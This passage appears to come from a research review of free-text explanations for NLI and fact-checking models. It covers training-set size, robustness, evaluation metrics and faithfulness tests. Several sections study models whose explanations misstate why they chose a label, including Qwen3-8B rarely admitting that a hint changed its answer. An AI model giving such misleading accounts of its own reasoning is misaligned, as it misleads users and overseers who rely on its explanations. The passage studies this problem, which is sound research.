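- by ambiguity, preferring examples whose label a model is unsure about
- by coverage, with a method called Fast-Vote-k
- by ambiguity, after an acceptability filter has removed poor explanations
- by coverage, after the same filter

Fast-Vote-k links each example to the ones most similar to it and picks examples that many others link to. It gives less weight to links from examples that already link to a chosen example, so the selection spreads over the whole dataset.

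The researchers trained 402 T5 models and 302 OLMo models. People could not rate the output of all of them, so the human study covered 13.

### A few hundred explanations against the full dataset

The table gives human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for models trained on e-SNLI.

| Model | Small training set | Score | Score with all of e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large | 64 examples per class | 0.679 | 0.678 |
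| OLMo-7B | 128 examples per class | 0.643 | 0.408 |

T5's explanations on unfamiliar datasets were no better after training on the full training set than after training on 64 examples per class. With three classes, the smaller set has 192 examples, and the full set is nearly 3,000 times larger. At the crowdworker prices estimated earlier, 192 explanations would cost roughly $170 to $390.

T5 had already been trained on MultiNLI labels, so it mainly needed to learn how to explain, and a few hundred examples seem to be enough for that. A model that hadn't been trained on natural language inference might need more.

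OLMo's explanations became much worse when it was trained on the full dataset. Yang and colleagues suggest that as the model trains on hundreds of thousands of short sentence pairs about photographs, it may forget knowledge from pretraining that it needs to explain other kinds of text. This is plausible because training on the full set updates the weights many more times than training on 384 examples. OLMo may instead have kept its knowledge but learned the style of e-SNLI so thoroughly that it explained everything in the same few patterns.

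Neither account explains why T5 was unaffected, and the 0.408 score comes from a single trained model, so an unlucky training run could also have contributed. The tested sizes jump from 384 examples to the whole dataset, so the point where the decline begins is unknown. A researcher with a large dataset of written explanations should therefore try training on a small part of it first.

The raters saw only explanations of correct labels, but a user would also see explanations of wrong ones. This difference matters more on unfamiliar datasets, where models make more mistakes. On some of the 19 datasets, certain models did no better than always choosing the most common label.

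### The source matters more than the selection

The choice between e-SNLI and e-FEVER affected results more than how the researchers selected examples from either. Models trained on e-FEVER generally predicted labels better, while those trained on e-SNLI generally received better scores for their explanations.

The better labels make sense, since two of the three test tasks involve checking a statement against evidence, as FEVER does. It is less clear why the explanations are better. The reason could be that people wrote one set of training explanations and a machine wrote the other, but the two datasets also differ in subject, length and task. Comparing human and machine explanations fairly would require both kinds for the same examples.

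Yang and colleagues' scoring method may also have favoured e-SNLI. For the hundreds of models that people did not rate, they relied on an acceptability score from an 11-billion-parameter classifier. Its training data included judgements of explanations for SNLI pairs, the pairs that e-SNLI explains, so it may score explanations in that style higher.

Of the four automatic measures compared, this score had the highest correlation with human ratings, at 0.484. That is high enough to detect large differences between groups of models but too low to rank two similar ones, so the score can't show, for example, whether one selection method is slightly better than another.

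Models that predicted labels more accurately also tended to have higher acceptability scores, partly because a wrong label is hard to justify. A researcher with a few labelled examples from a new dataset can therefore roughly estimate how well a model will explain its predictions on that dataset, without collecting any explanations.

The filtering methods can only reject explanations that have already been written, so they help with choosing from e-SNLI but not with deciding which new examples to have explained. Since selection made little difference, random choice is a reasonable default.

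### Longer inputs

Explanations were worse for inputs that were less like short sentence pairs. For T5 trained on all of e-SNLI, the average acceptability score (out of 100) was 44.4 on NLI, 28.9 on fact-checking and 19.6 on detecting false summaries. Human ratings fell in the same order, from 0.655 to 0.621 to 0.567.

Human ratings fall much less than the automatic score. People rated only explanations of correct labels, so their ratings leave out some of the failures on harder inputs. The classifier was also trained on short texts, so it may be less reliable when the premise is a whole article. The explanations probably get worse as the premise gets longer, but less steeply than the automatic score falls.

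The tasks also differ in more than length. A false summary may contain a single wrong name or number, and a good explanation has to identify the error and say what the article has instead. An e-SNLI explanation usually has to mention one thing in one sentence. T5 trained on all of e-FEVER did not follow the downward trend, which suggests that practice with longer evidence helps. If so, the decline partly results from training on e-SNLI and may not apply to every source dataset.

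### Does training with explanations make labels more robust?

A model that learns to give reasons might also rely less on accidental clues like those in SNLI. Its labels should then be more accurate on datasets where those clues mislead. Researchers have tested this idea several times, with conflicting results.

*Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhou and Tan, 2021) used HANS, a dataset built to defeat common shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. This fails when the premise is "if the psychologists ran, the programmers existed" and the hypothesis is "the psychologists ran". The items in HANS all come from sentence templates, so Zhou and Tan could write one explanation template for each of 118 sentence templates and fill in the words automatically.

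The explain-then-predict models were based on BERT and trained on 1 to 16 examples per template. The classifier received the original sentences and the generated explanation. The test items used familiar or new words, and familiar or new templates.

With 16 examples per template and familiar words, BLEU exceeded 90 on familiar templates and 60 on new ones. But the labels were always less accurate than those of a classifier trained without explanations. When the words were new, 99% of the explanations mentioned people or places not in the input. For a sentence about chaplains, a singer and an author, the model wrote about psychologists, a musician and a writer. First training the model on e-SNLI lowered this rate to about 60%.

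The design explains much of the failure, because the classifier takes the generated explanation as input, including errors such as an invented psychologist. When Zhou and Tan gave the classifier the correct explanations instead, accuracy rose sharply, so it could use good explanations.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, avoided this problem by putting the label first. They trained six models with 140 to 774 million parameters on 1,000 to 100,000 SNLI examples, and on up to 7,598 commonsense questions. They tested the NLI models on HANS, on pairs that people had edited to change the label, and on "hard" SNLI items, whose accidental clues point to a wrong label.

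The table shows results for BART-Large, trained on 1,000 NLI examples. The last two columns give the change in percentage points compared with training on labels alone. Shuffled explanations are human-written explanations attached to the wrong examples.

| Test set | Accuracy, labels only | With explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 84.6% | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Edited pairs | 71.2% | +1.8 | −2.1 |
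| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Hard SNLI items | 73.8% | +2.0 | −2.5 |

The gains were small, and accuracy on HANS was still about chance level. With more training data, explanations tended to make the NLI models rely more on accidental clues, although the pattern varied between model families. Larger models within a family generally benefited more. On commonsense questions, the gains on hard items were mostly within measurement uncertainty.

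The change with more data may occur because a model with 1,000 labels has little evidence about which words matter, and an explanation points to some of them. With 100,000 labels, the model can learn the task from the labels, and generating explanations may compete for its capacity. This would also fit the better results of larger models, but Ross and colleagues did not test the mechanism.

Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) report a much larger gain in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*. They planted artificial clues to the label in the training data. In one version of e-SNLI, every entailment example had a long input and all other examples had short ones. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1,000 such examples, with or without explanations, and tested it on ordinary data where length did not indicate the label.

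Averaged over four kinds of planted clue, GPT-3's accuracy on e-SNLI fell by 20.3 points when it trained on labels alone, but by only 4.9 points when it also learned to write an explanation before the label. With no planted clue, explanations lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 89.2%. On ComVE, accuracy after training on planted clues was almost the same with explanations (91.7%) as without them (91.9%).

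These results are compatible with those of Ross and colleagues. Ludan and colleagues used a small training set and a model with 175 billion parameters, the conditions under which explanations should help most. The clues in their training data also predicted the labels perfectly, so a model trained on labels alone could fit them without learning anything else. Accidental clues in real datasets are less reliable, which leaves less for explanations to correct.

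### Better reasons or just more text?

Any improvement in labels might come from the extra training text rather than the reasons in it. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) tested this outside NLI in *Regularization Through Reasoning*. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance, using ratings and explanations produced by language models. They trained each model on 10,000 conversations from one of six datasets, then tested it on that dataset and the other five.

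Explanations reduced the error on naturalness in 27 of the 30 transfers from one dataset to another. For example, they more than halved the error of a model trained on film dialogue and tested on questions about Amazon products. But the ratings in these datasets are averages of language models' scores, so most of the improvement is closer agreement with those models. The models trained with explanations also did better on 500 conversations rated by experts.

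Shah and colleagues then replaced each explanation with random words. Words drawn from the real explanations still reduced the error compared with training on ratings alone, but by less than the intact explanations did. Words from a dictionary helped much less consistently. The researchers suggest that the extra text keeps the model from fitting the ratings too closely, as noise sometimes does in image recognition.

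Shuffled explanations, by contrast, made BART-Large worse on most of its tests. A shuffled explanation is a fluent sentence about the wrong example, so it may teach the model to ignore the input, whereas a random list of words gives it nothing coherent to learn. Matching explanations worked best overall in both studies, so the content matters even if some of the benefit comes from having more text.

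The same issue arises for explanations in a prompt. *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning* (Honda and Oka, 2025) gave models eight solved examples, then tested them on eight datasets, including HANS, that were designed to differ from those examples. GPT-4o wrote the explanations for the examples. In one condition, each example had an explanation of its correct label. In another, each example had an explanation for every possible label, and the model had to give reasons for each label before choosing one.

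GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 72.3% over the eight datasets without explanations, 74.5% with explanations of the correct label and 77.2% with explanations of every label. Explanations did not help on SNLI, the source of the examples, where accuracy was 91.0% without them and 90.0% to 90.3% with them. Arguing for every label may keep the model from committing to its first answer, which helps more when that answer comes from a misleading resemblance. Arguing for every label requires more generated text per question, but only one human explanation per label.

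### Other languages

The 19 datasets in Yang and colleagues' study are all in English. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) studied explanations in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They prompted these models without training them to explain, so the study shows what a general model can do in these languages, but not whether training on English explanations would carry over to them.

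The researchers machine-translated test items from e-SNLI, FEVER and a hate-speech dataset. For each item, the model gave a label, copied the words it treated as evidence, and wrote an explanation in either the input language or English. Labels stayed fairly accurate after translation. On e-SNLI, Qwen's accuracy was 84.7% in English and 79.4% in Bengali, the lowest of the five languages. Asking for the explanation in English instead of the input language changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

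The cited evidence did change with the language of the explanation. Banerjee and colleagues tested this evidence by masking the cited words and checking whether the model's label changed. On the Hindi version of e-SNLI, Qwen's label changed 71.9% of the time when it explained in Hindi and 46.1% when it explained in English. The rate was lower for English explanations in all 24 combinations of model, task and language, and the difference was statistically significant in 19.

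In one hate-speech example, Llama's evidence included a Chinese slur when it explained in Chinese. Its English explanation left out the slur and cited more general hostile words, and masking those words did not change the label. An English-speaking moderator would have read a reasonable explanation that omitted the most important word.

This is a warning for anyone planning to reuse English explanation data by having a model read one language and explain in another. But the masking test covers only the copied words, not the explanation itself. Translated test items may also lack the slang and local references of text originally written in those languages.

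### Expert subjects

There is less evidence that explaining carries over to subjects that require expertise. Yang and colleagues' fact-checking datasets include claims about science, climate change and Covid-19, but a model can often compare such a claim with its evidence without knowing the subject. If the evidence is a finding that a drug had no effect on mortality, a model trained on photo captions may still explain why this contradicts the claim that the drug saves lives. It would have more trouble if the explanation depended on information missing from the evidence, such as why a trial was too small to detect an effect.

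*Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims* (2020) introduced the PUBHEALTH dataset and reports that training on health claims improved both fact-checking and explanations in that field. Journalists had already explained these claims, so the researchers could train on them directly instead of relying on transfer from another subject. The result suggests that explanations from the target field are worth using when they are available. It doesn't show how many a model would need if it had already learned to explain from e-SNLI, which matters to a hospital or laboratory with only a few dozen expert explanations.

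## Judging the explanations: convincing to readers, true of the model

Nearly all the results so far come from comparing generated explanations with human ones or from having people rate them. Both methods measure plausibility, though comparison with human text measures it badly. Neither can detect when a convincing explanation has nothing to do with why the model chose its label.

### One reference, many good explanations

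Camburu and colleagues stopped using BLEU for e-SNLI because their model scored about as well as a human writer even though only about a third of its explanations were correct. A single human reference is a poor standard because it covers only one of several valid explanations. In an example from *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (Schuff, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a man plays the accordion while happy people pass by, and the hypothesis is that he performs a mime act while angry people glare at him. One model's explanation of the contradiction was that happy people are not angry people, and another's was that the man can't do both acts at once. A human writer could have made either point, and BLEU would then give a low score to the explanation that made the other. More references help only partly, since Camburu and colleagues already scored each explanation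 against two human ones.

Schuff and colleagues had crowdworkers rate explanations from seven models, along with the human explanations from e-SNLI, on 100 sentence pairs. The models' BLEU scores ranged from 18.84 to 29.01, but raters did not accept significantly more explanations from the highest-scoring model than from the lowest. The only two significant differences favoured a model with a BLEU of 27.09 over models just below 20, so a large gap in BLEU can reflect a difference in how many explanations readers accept. With only 100 pairs, the study could have missed moderate differences. But a gain of two or three points, which is typical of published improvements, is very weak evidence of how readers will judge the explanations.

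Even the same explanations can get different scores from different software. Schuff and colleagues calculated a score of 29.01 for WT5-11B, whereas Narang and colleagues had reported 33.7.

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) points out that a model can get a higher BLEU score by arguing against its own prediction. Suppose the correct label is entailment and the model predicts contradiction. The human explanation argues for entailment, so the model's explanation will score higher if it does too. Learned measures such as BERTScore have the same problem when they compare the model's explanation with the human one.

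### Explanations of wrong labels

Most studies avoid this problem by scoring explanations only where the label is correct. By that measure, 34.68% of the explanations from Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain model were correct. Over all 100 items they graded, the model gave both a correct label and a correct explanation only about 28% of the time.

The rule also discards some of the most informative explanations, since a model's mistakes matter at least as much as its successes for understanding how it decides. In one e-SNLI item, the model overlooked that someone in the premise was facing the camera, and it predicted neutral instead of entailment. Camburu and colleagues note that its explanation was otherwise correct. The explanation could have shown a reader what the model missed, but it adds nothing to the score.

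### Why imitation does not ensure faithfulness

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise is that a person is getting ready to roll a bowling ball, and the hypothesis is that a person is napping on the couch. WT5-11B predicted contradiction and explained that nobody can do both at the same time. The model may have reached the label by this reasoning, or it may have relied on the word "napping", since words about sleep appear mostly in contradictory hypotheses in this dataset.

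Training would not push that model towards a different explanation. A person wrote the target explanation after looking at the input and the correct label, so it contains no information about how the model uses the input. A model that relies on "napping" and a model that compares the two activities are trained on the same target. Narang and colleagues acknowledged this risk for WT5.

A model trained this way could still give faithful explanations if it learned to use the same internal information for the label and the explanation. This is hard to check because the real reasoning behind a prediction is usually unknown, as *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) notes. Researchers therefore mostly change the input and see how this affects the label and the explanation.

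### Do labels and explanations depend on the same input?

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested the minimal requirement that a model's labels and explanations should be associated. They used T5-Base models that output a label and then an explanation.

The first test added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words. If the labels broke down at one level of noise and the explanations at another, the two could not be closely connected. On the three-choice version of CoS-E, both held up at a noise variance of 15 and broke down by 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model answered "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a variance of 15. At 20 it gave no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger".

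This is weak evidence of a connection. Both outputs come from the same network, so noise strong enough to turn its text into gibberish would probably ruin both even if they depended on different information.

The second test is more specific. The researchers measured the importance of each input token for the label by how strongly the label's score reacts to a small change in the token's vector $x_i$:

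$$a_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i}\, \ell_{\text{label}} \rVert_1$$

Here $\ell_{\text{label}}$ is the model's score for the predicted label before conversion to a probability. They measured importance for the explanation in the same way, adding up the values for all the explanation's tokens. Then they hid the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens, retrained the model and compared the result with that of hiding random tokens.

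Hiding the tokens that mattered for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than hiding random ones, and hiding the tokens that mattered for the label damaged the explanations. T5 therefore passed both tests. But two unrelated models, one for labels and one for explanations, might pass the second test too, because both tasks depend on words such as "hamburger" and "friends" more than on "the". Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

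### Contradictory explanations

Another approach is to search for explanations that cannot both be true. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, did this with the 2018 explain-then-predict model that uses attention. For each explanation the model gave on the SNLI test set, their procedure was:

1. Write statements that contradict it, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into the template of another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
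2. Give each statement and the original premise to a second network, which has learned to work backwards from an explanation to a hypothesis.
3. Run the original model on the new hypothesis and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

In one case, the premise was that a man is snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the model predicted entailment because "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis that he is outside, it predicted contradiction because "Snowboarding is not done outside."

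The search found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. The researchers checked 100 by hand and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic pairs from 9,824 test items, or 4.5%. The true number is probably higher, because the search required an exact match and so missed contradictions worded differently. But three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed, so ordinary use might not reveal many.

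The researchers stress that a contradiction does not prove that either explanation is unfaithful. In this model, a classifier predicts the label from the explanation alone, so the false statement about snowboarding led to the wrong label, and the explanation revealed a real mistake. In a predict-then-explain model, the same contradiction could come from the explanation step alone.

### Can an observer predict the model from its explanation?

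An explanation that describes how a model works should help an observer predict the model's output. But an explanation can also help the observer by giving the answer away, so Hase and colleagues designed a score that separates the two effects.

Their observer is a T5-Base model trained to predict another model's labels. It makes three predictions for each example, from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as "leaking" the label. The researchers then calculate how much the explanation adds to the input, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two results:

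$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Each $\Delta$ is the observer's accuracy with the input and explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 10 lower it by 20 points. Overall accuracy rises by 16 points, but the score is zero.

Hase and colleagues compared four designs, all built from T5-Base:

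- Joint, without label: one model learns both tasks but does not see its label when it explains.
- Joint, with label: one model learns both tasks and explains the label it has predicted.
- Explanation first: one model explains the input, and a second reads the input and explanation to choose a label.
- One explanation per label: one model argues for every possible label, and a second chooses the label by comparing the arguments.

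| Explanations | LAS, SNLI | BLEU, SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | BLEU, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 | – | 14.73 | – |
| Joint, without label | −15.83 | 19.54 | −7.07 | 6.33 |
| Joint, with label | 4.34 | 19.41 | −1.31 | 5.43 |
| Explanation first | 0.55 | 19.96 | 3.76 | 7.12 |
| One explanation per label | 6.74 | 20.94 | 10.32 | 7.14 |

On SNLI, BLEU hardly distinguishes the designs, while LAS varies by more than 22 points. The joint model that is not given its label did worst because its non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the observer. Providing the label helped in both pairs of designs.

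The score is less precise than it looks. By the observer's estimate, about 97% of human explanations in e-SNLI leak the label, so half of their score depends on the remaining 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the best design on SNLI is about 4.5 points either way, so its score can't be distinguished from that of the human explanations. An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's label without describing what caused the model to choose it. For example, if a model predicts contradiction because of the word "napping", but its explanation is that people can't nap and bowl at once, the observer will still predict the label correctly.

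Hase and colleagues also tried to train for this quality directly, with little success. They rewarded joint models for explanations that helped the observer and penalised them for explanations that let the observer predict the label without the input. For the joint model that sees its label, this reduced the share of leaking explanations on CoS-E from 85.58% to 75.21%. But with the more stable of their two training methods, only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

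### Words that change the label but go unmentioned

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, looked for specific causes that an explanation leaves out. They inserted a few words into an input and kept the cases where the model's label changed. If the new explanation mentioned none of the inserted words, they counted it as unfaithful.

In one example, the premise mentions a man in a black suit. When the hypothesis changed from "A tall person in a suit" to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label changed from neutral to contradiction. The colour is a reasonable cause, but the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person."

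The researchers searched for insertions by trying random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, and by training a T5 model to propose words that would change the label. The table combines the results of both methods. The first three columns of figures give the share of all test items for which the researchers found an insertion that changed the label but was not mentioned in the explanation.

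| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE | Second test, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, without label | 34.63% | 51.06% | 48.20% | 36.9% |
| Joint, with label | 31.05% | 48.62% | 42.90% | 40.3% |
| Explanation first | 35.63% | 59.04% | 48.70% | 22.7% |
| One explanation per label | 37.04% | 52.02% | 51.90% | 28.5% |

These figures are the share of items for which at least one of many insertions produced a failure, not the share of all explanations that are unfaithful. Trying more insertions per item would produce higher figures. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* uses 20 insertions per example, all written by a GPT model, so its rates would not be comparable.

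When inserting words changed the label, the explanations failed to mention those words between 49% and 58% of the time on e-SNLI and between 82% and 88% of the time on CoS-E. Some explanations could have paraphrased the inserted words, but one of the researchers read 800 explanations and found none that did.

Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an insertion may change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to other words. An explanation that mentions those words could then be partly right. A model could also pass the test every time by repeating the whole input in every explanation.

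Their second test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation. One model predicted neutral and explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. When the researchers used "People are talking" as the premise and "They are having a chat" as the hypothesis, the model predicted entailment, which contradicted its earlier explanation. They could rebuild only 39% to 45% of e-SNLI items this way, and between 17% and 24% of those produced a different label. For ComVE, they replaced the sensible sentence with the explanation and checked whether the model picked the same nonsensical sentence.

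The designs rank differently on the two tests. On ComVE, the joint model that sees its label did best on insertions and worst on rebuilt inputs. The design with one explanation per label, which did best in Hase and colleagues' comparison, had the most unmentioned insertions on both e-SNLI and ComVE. So a single faithfulness score is not enough to choose between designs. In these tests, explanations from all four designs often left out something that affected the label.

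### Making the label depend on the explanation

Researchers can try to build faithfulness into a model instead of testing for it afterwards. The main example is NILE, by Kumar and Talukdar, which has a separate explanation generator for each label. In the full version, a classifier reads the sentence pair with each of the three explanations and chooses the label whose explanation fits best.

Kumar and Talukdar designed it this way because generating an explanation before the label does not guarantee that the label depends on what the explanation says. A generator that writes only one explanation must already have selected a label, and the form of the sentence can reveal it. For example, "X implies Y" suggests entailment whatever X and Y are, so the classifier only has to recognise the template.

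NILE's classifier could use a similar shortcut. If it recognises that an explanation argues for entailment, it can ignore the content and judge from the two sentences whether entailment is correct. To prevent this, the researchers also trained it on mismatched explanations. For an entailment pair, it had to score the correct explanation higher than entailment explanations taken from other pairs.

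They tested the result by replacing every explanation with a random one for the same label:

| Version of NILE | Accuracy with matching explanations | With shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Without mismatched training | 91.6% | 88.1% |
| With mismatched training | 91.3% | 35.3% |

Without the extra training, the labels depended little on the explanations. With it, substituting random explanations reduced accuracy almost to the level of guessing, so the label did depend on whether the explanation matched the sentences. But a random explanation is usually about a different scene, so the classifier may only have learned to check for shared words. Changing a single fact in an otherwise suitable explanation would be a harder test.

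The classifier also reads the original sentences, so a word in them can affect the label without appearing in any explanation. Removing the sentences prevents this but lowers accuracy, especially on unfamiliar text. The best classifier that saw only explanations reached 88.11% on SNLI and 61.33% on MNLI, compared with 91.49% and 79.29% for one that ignored explanations. The full version with mismatched training reached 90.73% and 72.91%.

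Dhaini and colleagues also included a test in which a model answers a question from an explanation alone, rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and then answers again from the new text. If its answer changes to match, the model can use the explanation, but this doesn't show that it used the explanation for its original answer.

Sun's thesis includes a different approach, the graph-guided framework that Yuan and colleagues published in 2025, which uses highlights to guide the generation of free text. Highlights can come from the model itself, for example by deleting words and measuring the effect on the prediction, so they can contain information about the model that human explanations lack. If deleting "napping" changes the prediction far more than deleting any other word, the generator can be told so. But errors in the highlights will carry over to the text, and a highlight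 doesn't show how the model used the word. The generator has to supply that part itself, and it may give a reason that sounds right but isn't true of the model.

### Does it matter how many human explanations there are?

None of these tests compares a model trained on 50 explanations with one trained on half a million. Hase and colleagues came closest when they trained their SNLI models on 10% of the data, and they report that the full dataset led to the same conclusions. But 10% is still about 55,000 explanations, and they reduced the labels by the same proportion.

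Training on fewer human explanations could make a model's explanations more true of the model or less. The model has less opportunity to copy the writers' habits, such as the templates that reveal a label in e-SNLI. But several methods that reduce the need for human explanations also weaken the connection between the label and the explanation. When Jang and Lukasiewicz trained separate models for labels and explanations, the second model received a label but no information about how the first had chosen it, so its explanation could be true of the first model only by coincidence. Explanations that GPT-3 writes as training data for another model are even less connected to that model's predictions, since they reflect how GPT-3 would justify a label it was given.

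The number of written explanations probably matters less than their source. Explanations written by people contain no information about the computation in the model that learns from them, whether there are 50 or 500,000.

### Training on facts about the model itself

Researchers can also take the training targets from the model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran experiments on a "target" model and trained an "explainer" to describe the results. If $M$ is the target model, $q$ a question about it and $T(M, q)$ the answer that the experiment gives, the loss is

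$$L = -\log p(T(M, q) \mid q)$$

Unlike a human explanation, this answer changes if the target model works differently. The researchers trained explainers for three kinds of question:

- What does a feature represent? A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors that becomes active for certain inputs, such as names of cities.
- How does the output change if an internal vector from another input replaces the original one?
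- How does the answer change if part of the input is missing?

The third kind is closest to explaining a prediction. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A" at the end. The hint sometimes changed the model's answer. The explainer had to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and if so, to what.

The table compares three explainers: one trained from a copy of the target, one trained from another model of similar size, and the target itself without explainer training. For features, the score is a language model's rating of how well the description matches a reference. For the other questions, it is the percentage of completely correct answers.

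| Question | Copy of the target | Other model | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Replaced internal vectors | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Removed hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Only 8.6% of the untrained model's explanations included a statement that the hint had made a difference, although it did so in about half the cases. Training therefore corrected a serious error in the model's account of its own behaviour.

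Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own computations, but similarity to the model being explained seems to be enough. An earlier Llama model and an instruction-tuned one described the features of Llama-3.1-8B as well as a copy of it did, with scores of 77.0 and 77.1. In the hint experiment, a copy of Qwen may do well only because it can predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. It would then predict behaviour correctly without capturing the mechanism, which would still be more than most free-text explanations achieve.

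The method needs no human-written explanations, but it needs many labels. With 1,024 feature descriptions for each of 31 layers, about 32,000 in total, the copy of Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores, which came from a training set more than a hundred times larger. Existing automated methods supply the feature descriptions, and the other answers come from running the target model with and without a change, so producing the labels takes mostly computing time.

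Explainers trained on features could also describe complete internal vectors from ordinary text, where the copy of Llama scored 49.7 and Qwen 21.1. But the researchers trained separately for each kind of question, so their results don't show that learning to answer one kind helps with another. In the hint experiment, they also told the explainer which part of the input to consider, whereas a user usually doesn't know what to ask about.

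The February 2026 version of the paper cites newer work by Karvonen and colleagues that scales up a related method, in which a model answers questions about another model's internal vectors. None of the experiments by Li and colleagues produces explanations like those in e-SNLI. Their answers about hints describe whether the output changes and what it becomes, but not why. An explanation that is both faithful and informative would have to combine such facts with language learned from people.

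### Can an unfaithful explanation still help?

Sun distinguishes usefulness from both plausibility and faithfulness. An explanation is useful if it helps someone achieve a goal, such as making a better decision. Usefulness is a reasonable defence of plausible explanations. If a model labels a claim false and its explanation is that the cited report gives a different year, a reader can look up the year. The explanation is useful even if the model produced the label some other way.

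The defence is weaker when the reader cannot check the reason. A doctor can confirm that a patient has a condition, but not that the condition makes death within 30 days likely in the way the explanation implies. The doctor then has to decide whether to trust the model, and an explanation that doesn't reflect how the model works gives no good basis for that decision.

In Hase and colleagues' study, three of the researchers took the place of the automatic observer for 600 examples. Their predictions were compared with a model's labels for half of the examples and with human labels for the other half. According to the published counts, the explanation turned a wrong prediction into a right one 105 times, turned a right one into a wrong one 57 times and made no difference 438 times, a net gain in accuracy of 8 percentage points. Different people made the predictions with and without the explanation,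 so some of the changes in both directions are noise. The participants were also experts who knew the purpose of the study.

Crowdworkers' ratings in the same study are less encouraging, because raters did not prefer the explanations that helped the automatic observer. On a five-point scale, SNLI explanations that gave away the label averaged 3.21, compared with 3.02 for the others. Among those that gave away the label, explanations that corrected the observer's prediction averaged 3.18, and those that made no difference averaged 3.25. People seem to reward an explanation for clearly supporting an answer, whether or not it is useful.

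Neither result shows whether explanations help people recognize when a model is wrong. A study of that question has to report correct and incorrect labels separately, because an explanation that makes people more trusting will lead them to accept more correct labels but also more incorrect ones. Suppose explanations raise the share of correct labels people accept from 70% to 85%, and the share of incorrect labels they accept from 40% to 60%. If the model is right 80% of the time, people make the right decision in 76% of cases instead of 68%. If it is right only half the time, the figure falls from 65% to 62.5%. Convincing explanations are therefore most likely to do harm when the model is inaccurate, as many of the models trained on a few dozen examples were.
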